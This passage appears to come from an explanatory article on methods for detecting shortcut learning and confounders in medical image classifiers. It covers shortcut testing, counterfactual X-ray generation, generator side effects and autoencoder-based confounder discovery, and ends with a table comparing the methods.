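As expected, the effusion results show a strong correlation in the biased data and no significant one in the balanced data. Because the researchers set $\lambda$ themselves, this is better evidence of shortcut use than a correlation among networks that happen to differ. They also found that classifiers for an enlarged heart were less fair the more strongly they encoded race, and that some of the fairer versions were as accurate as the original.

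The acne model encoded age and missed more cases in older patients, but weakening the encoding did not reliably make it fairer. Brown and colleagues conclude that something else caused the unfairness, perhaps differences in how a condition can look across groups. The evidence for this is limited, because the correlation for acne (−0.18) is only slightly weaker than the one treated as evidence of a shortcut for effusion (−0.22).

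Brown and colleagues state that the test detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its size. It needs a record of the attribute for every patient, and it is unreliable if changing $\lambda$ doesn't produce wide variation in how strongly the models encode that attribute. It also evaluates a training method, so a hospital that has bought a finished classifier can't use it.

### Images that show what would have to change

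A counterfactual image shows how a picture would look if something about it were different. In the earlier hair-colour example, the occlusion map gave only the sum of $a$, the weight of colour, and $b$, the weight of length. If a generator shortens the hair and changes nothing else, the score falls by exactly $b$, so the edit can separate the effects of two properties found in the same part of the image.

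DeGrave and colleagues used generated images to look for differences that nobody had named. They trained one network, $G$, to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and another, $F$, to do the reverse. They trained each against a separate network that learned to distinguish its output from real X-rays. An additional penalty kept $F(G(x))$ close to the original image $x$, which made the networks less likely to produce an X-ray of a different patient.

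The networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they often also added or removed laterality markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders. These changes show how the two collections differ, whether or not a classifier uses those differences. The researchers' COVID-19 classifiers reliably reversed their predictions when given the altered X-rays, so at least some of the changes affected the predictions, but these could have been the changes to the lungs alone. Swapping only the markers was a more specific test.

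In 2024, researchers examined a classifier that predicted a patient's sex from magnified photographs of skin with an AUC of about 0.78. They adjusted a random artificial image until the classifier assigned a probability of at least 95% to the patient being female, then did the same for male. They compared 1,000 such pairs by eye and noticed differences in redness, pigmentation, rulers and gel. They had already spotted hair and stickers by grouping similar photographs.

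They then checked these suspects, along with age, by giving some test images more weight than others so that each feature was equally common in men and women. They measured the share of performance that a feature explains as

$$\frac{\text{AUC before} - \text{AUC after}}{\text{AUC before} - 0.5}$$

Hair explained about 37% of the classifier's performance, and all the suspected confounders together explained about 44%, so more than half remained unexplained. Stickers explained almost nothing, but only two test images contained one. By the same measure, the patient and hospital variables explained 93% of the hip-fracture classifier's performance, since its AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

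### Editing one attribute and watching the classifier

When researchers already suspect that an attribute is a shortcut, they can use an image generator to change it directly. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) did this for the direction of the X-ray beam in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. They trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong associations between beam direction and disease. They then generated versions of the test X-rays as if the beam had come from the other side.

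The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no association to 47% with the strongest one. The classifiers' AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it didn't clearly reveal the shortcut. Unlike matching, this test doesn't need a test set without the association.

But even the classifier trained without an association changed 11% of its predictions, so a developer with only one classifier wouldn't know whether a figure such as 15% was a cause for concern. The generator may have caused some of these changes. In a separate check, another classifier found the original effusion status in only 73% of X-rays after the generator changed the beam direction, compared with 83% after it changed the patient's age. That classifier also makes mistakes, so the generator's true error rate is unclear.

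*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for another. Its generator takes a normal chest X-ray and a short description, such as "right upper lobe mass", and adds the disease to the image. All four existing models tested changed their predictions for other diseases in response. Even in the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points, meaning that the X-ray moved up that far in the model's ranking.

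Two radiologists checked 800 of the edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. They also found an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays to which the generator had added fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those with any other added disease. The 92% is medically plausible, because fluid in the lungs often comes from a weak heart. But if a model reports an enlarged heart after the generator has added a hernia, it may be correct, because the generator may have enlarged the heart too. Most of the edited X-rays showed no medically unrelated disease, so if adding fluid changes a model's hernia prediction, for example, the change is harder to attribute to a hernia that the generator also added.

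Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on real and edited X-rays together. This greatly reduced its responses to the wrong disease but introduced a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction. Each edited X-ray had been given only one disease, so the model became less likely to report a second one.

### When the generator changes too much

A generator trained on images in which attributes occur together may change one when told to change another. In the hair example, suppose the generator also darkens the hair in 30% of the photographs where it shortens the hair. The score then falls by $b + 0.3a$ on average. A model that uses only colour, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, would appear to depend on length.

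Min, You and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, measured this problem in chest X-rays. After earlier editing systems changed the disease shown in an X-ray, a classifier often no longer recognised the patient's race. Its AUC was 0.996 on real X-rays but only about 0.80 on images from RadEdit and 0.79 on images from BiomedJourney. The correlation between predicted and actual age fell from 0.89 to 0.48 with RadEdit and 0.64 with BiomedJourney. Someone testing a disease classifier on these images could mistake a response to race or age for a response to disease.

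Min and colleagues' own system restricts changes to the region where the disease should appear, and it scored 0.98 for race and 0.83 for age. It scored 0.96 and 0.82 without that restriction, so other parts of its design account for most of the improvement. The restriction also can't help with changes of sex, age or beam direction, because these affect the whole image.

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a common technique for making edits stronger also shifts the apparent race and sex of patients, and proposes a version that reduces these shifts. People can remove some faulty edits from sets of face photographs. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators checked whether editing a person's sex had also changed attributes such as blond or grey hair. Such checks work less well for X-rays, because radiologists can barely recognise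 race in them. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their edited X-rays may contain changes that human readers cannot see.

### Letting an autoencoder list the differences

Müller and colleagues look for confounders in a dataset without examining an existing model, such as a disease classifier. They train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers (ten for the lemon photographs, 32 for their other datasets) and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training penalises poor reconstructions and encourages the numbers to vary independently, so each may come to represent one property, such as brightness or size.

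The next step is to rank these numbers, called latent dimensions, by how well they separate the classes. If $p(z_j \mid c)$ is the distribution of dimension $j$ among images of class $c$, the first measure is the largest distance between any two classes:

$$D_j = \max_{c,\,c'} W\big(p(z_j \mid c),\; p(z_j \mid c')\big)$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If dimension $j$ averages −1 for good lemons and 1 for bad ones, and the two distributions have the same shape, the distance is 2. The second measure uses a simple classifier trained on the latent dimensions and is the sum of the absolute weights the classifier gives to each dimension.

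A person then inspects the highest-ranked dimensions. The software takes an image, varies one dimension while keeping the others fixed, and shows what the decoder produces. In the lemon images, varying one dimension made the fruit look closer or further away.

| Dataset | Confounder | Rank by distance | Rank by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemons | Zoom | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
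| Coloured digits | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

Each confounder was among the top three dimensions, so a person had few to inspect. In CelebA, the method revealed gender, which the researchers could not recognise in their heatmaps. However, only the zoom in the lemon photographs was a new discovery. The other confounders were already known, and knowing the answer makes it easier to recognise gender or position in a series of blurry reconstructions.

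The method also assumes that properties vary independently, and a confounder violates that assumption. In the COVID-19 X-rays, the dimension that changed the patient's position also changed the appearance of the lungs, so a viewer had to work out that it mixed a confounder with possible signs of disease. The results depend on the number of dimensions and on the weight of the independence penalty, which the researchers tuned separately for each dataset, using values from 1.25 to 10. They also shrank the images to 128 by 128 pixels. At that size, a small text tag contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the autoencoder might ignore it.

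### From association to use

The autoencoder shows that zoom differs between good and bad lemons, but not that any classifier uses zoom. Müller and colleagues call such a correlation "a necessary, but not sufficient requirement" for a shortcut. Tests of a model's internal features have a similar limit. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines many such tests and counts it as a sign of a shortcut if the features still reveal an attribute among images with the same label. This shows that the model encodes the attribute, which can be harmless. The tests often disagreed, and three of the 13 compared reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none.

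| Test | Must someone name the confounder first? | What can a positive result show? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched test set | Yes, and record it for each image | The classifier's performance depends on the matched variables |
| Shortcut testing | Yes, and record it for each image | Models trained this way become less fair by encoding the attribute |
| Editing a chosen attribute | Yes | The classifier uses the attribute, if the edit changes nothing else |
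| Generating images that reverse a classifier's prediction | No | The classifier uses something among the visible changes |
| Generating images that turn one class into another | No | The classes differ in this way in the dataset |
| Autoencoder | No | The classes differ in this way in the dataset |

A developer can use one of the last three tests to find a possible shortcut and one of the first three to check it. For the lemons, the check could be to crop photographs of good fruit so that they look like close-ups, then count how many the classifier now labels as bad. Müller and colleagues did not run this check, so it is still unknown whether a lemon classifier would rely on zoom.
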